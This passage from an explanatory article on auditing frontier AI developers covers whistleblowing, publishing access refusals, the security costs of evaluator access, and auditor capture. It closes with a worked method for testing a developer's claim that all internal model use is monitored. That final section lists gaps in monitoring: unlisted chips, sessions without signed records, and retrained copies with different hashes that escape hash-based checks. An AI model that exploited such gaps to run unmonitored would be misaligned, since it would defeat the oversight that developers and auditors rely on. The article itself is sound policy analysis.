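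Anonymity is hard to protect when only three people know about the machines. A written rule that any employee may talk to the auditor without a manager present would cost almost nothing and might help more people than a bounty. Employees would have to trust the rule, which is harder after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders.

Part of this measure is already becoming law in Illinois, through a ban on retaliating against certain staff who report violations. Bounties for reporting hidden computing are still a proposal.

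### A right to publish refusals

An auditor can't force a developer to open a file, but she can tell readers if it refuses. OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce do this in their pilot, which hasn't yet produced a report. Before reporting a refusal, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take its concerns directly to the committee.

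Brundage and colleagues go further. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can. How much it should count depends on who refuses. Suppose 80% of developers monitor their models as they claim. If 10% of those refuse to show their logs, and so do 40% of the rest, the chance that a developer that refuses is monitoring properly is

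(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.5

or 50%, down from 80%. If honest developers refuse just as often as dishonest ones, a refusal tells the reader nothing. Secure enclaves and the other RUSI controls therefore make refusals more informative, because they leave honest developers with fewer reasons to refuse.

Publishing the requests a developer refuses takes little effort, but it covers only requests the auditor thinks to make. She may also avoid asking for things she expects the developer to refuse, particularly if she wants to return the next year, which would make the published list shorter.

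### How access can backfire

Every extra person with access is another target for thieves, and a theft of the weights could do far more damage than the faults the evaluators are looking for. If each evaluator's account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 2% with two accounts and about 10% with ten. Placing several organisations inside each developer, as the AI Evaluator Forum requests, would therefore require stronger security.

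Access can also make evaluators too friendly with the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines teams inside a developer that audit it and report to the board. It finds that in-house auditors expose less information to outsiders than a fully outsourced team, but may raise greater concerns about independence. An embedded evaluator is still an outsider, but after a year among the staff she may begin to see their shortcuts as reasonable. Factory auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had been to the factory before.

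Auditors becoming lenient is a particular problem for AAL-3, which keeps the same lead auditor for several years. Brundage and colleagues would have someone other than the developer pay her, and would let an oversight body inspect her work. Sending a second team to repeat some of her checks would test more directly whether she had become lenient.

An auditor can limit both risks by asking for the access each claim requires. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the underlying point in its title. To find out whether a developer monitors its agents, she mostly needs records of what ran and what the monitoring software read, and doesn't need a copy of the weights.

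### Testing the claim that "all internal use of this model is monitored"

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Suppose a developer claims that "all internal use of this model is monitored". The auditor first has to settle what this means, for example that whenever the model runs inside the company, software reads everything it does and sends suspicious actions to a person.

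The developer commits to its monitoring log every evening. Its processors also sign a record whenever they load the model. The auditor compares the two. If the processors recorded 50,000 sessions in a week and the monitoring log contains 49,400, 600 sessions are missing from the log. Even one unmonitored session makes the developer's claim to monitor all sessions false.

If the two lists match, she draws 300 sessions at random and checks that the software read each one from beginning to end. A clean sample would suggest that it fails in fewer than about 1% of sessions, which is good but doesn't show that it reads all of them. She can also run harmless imitations of forbidden actions, without warning the monitoring team, and see whether anyone responds. Employees can tell her in confidence about any tools or machines she has missed. If the developer won't let her inspect one of its data centres,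 she says so in her report.

All five measures together would still leave gaps.

| Words in the claim | What the auditor can check | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| "All" | Whether every session the processors recorded appears in the monitoring log | Sessions on chips that the developer didn't list or that don't sign records |
| "Internal use" | Uses that appear in the records or that employees report | Uses that nobody recorded or reported |
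| "This model" | Whether the processors loaded a model with the same hash | Retrained copies that the developer didn't declare |
| "Is monitored" | Whether the software and staff catch the actions she imitates | Whether they would catch a trick she hasn't thought of |

An auditor who searches for a model by its hash would miss retrained copies, because changing even one number in the model changes the hash. The developer could leave a retrained copy unmonitored and still say, more or less truthfully, that it monitors all use of "this model". The auditor should make the claim cover every version derived from the model, but she would still need the developer, an employee or a statistical comparison to identify those versions.

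Without signed records from the hardware, an auditor would have to start from the developer's own list of sessions. Today, she could conclude at most that the software had read every session she sampled from that list.
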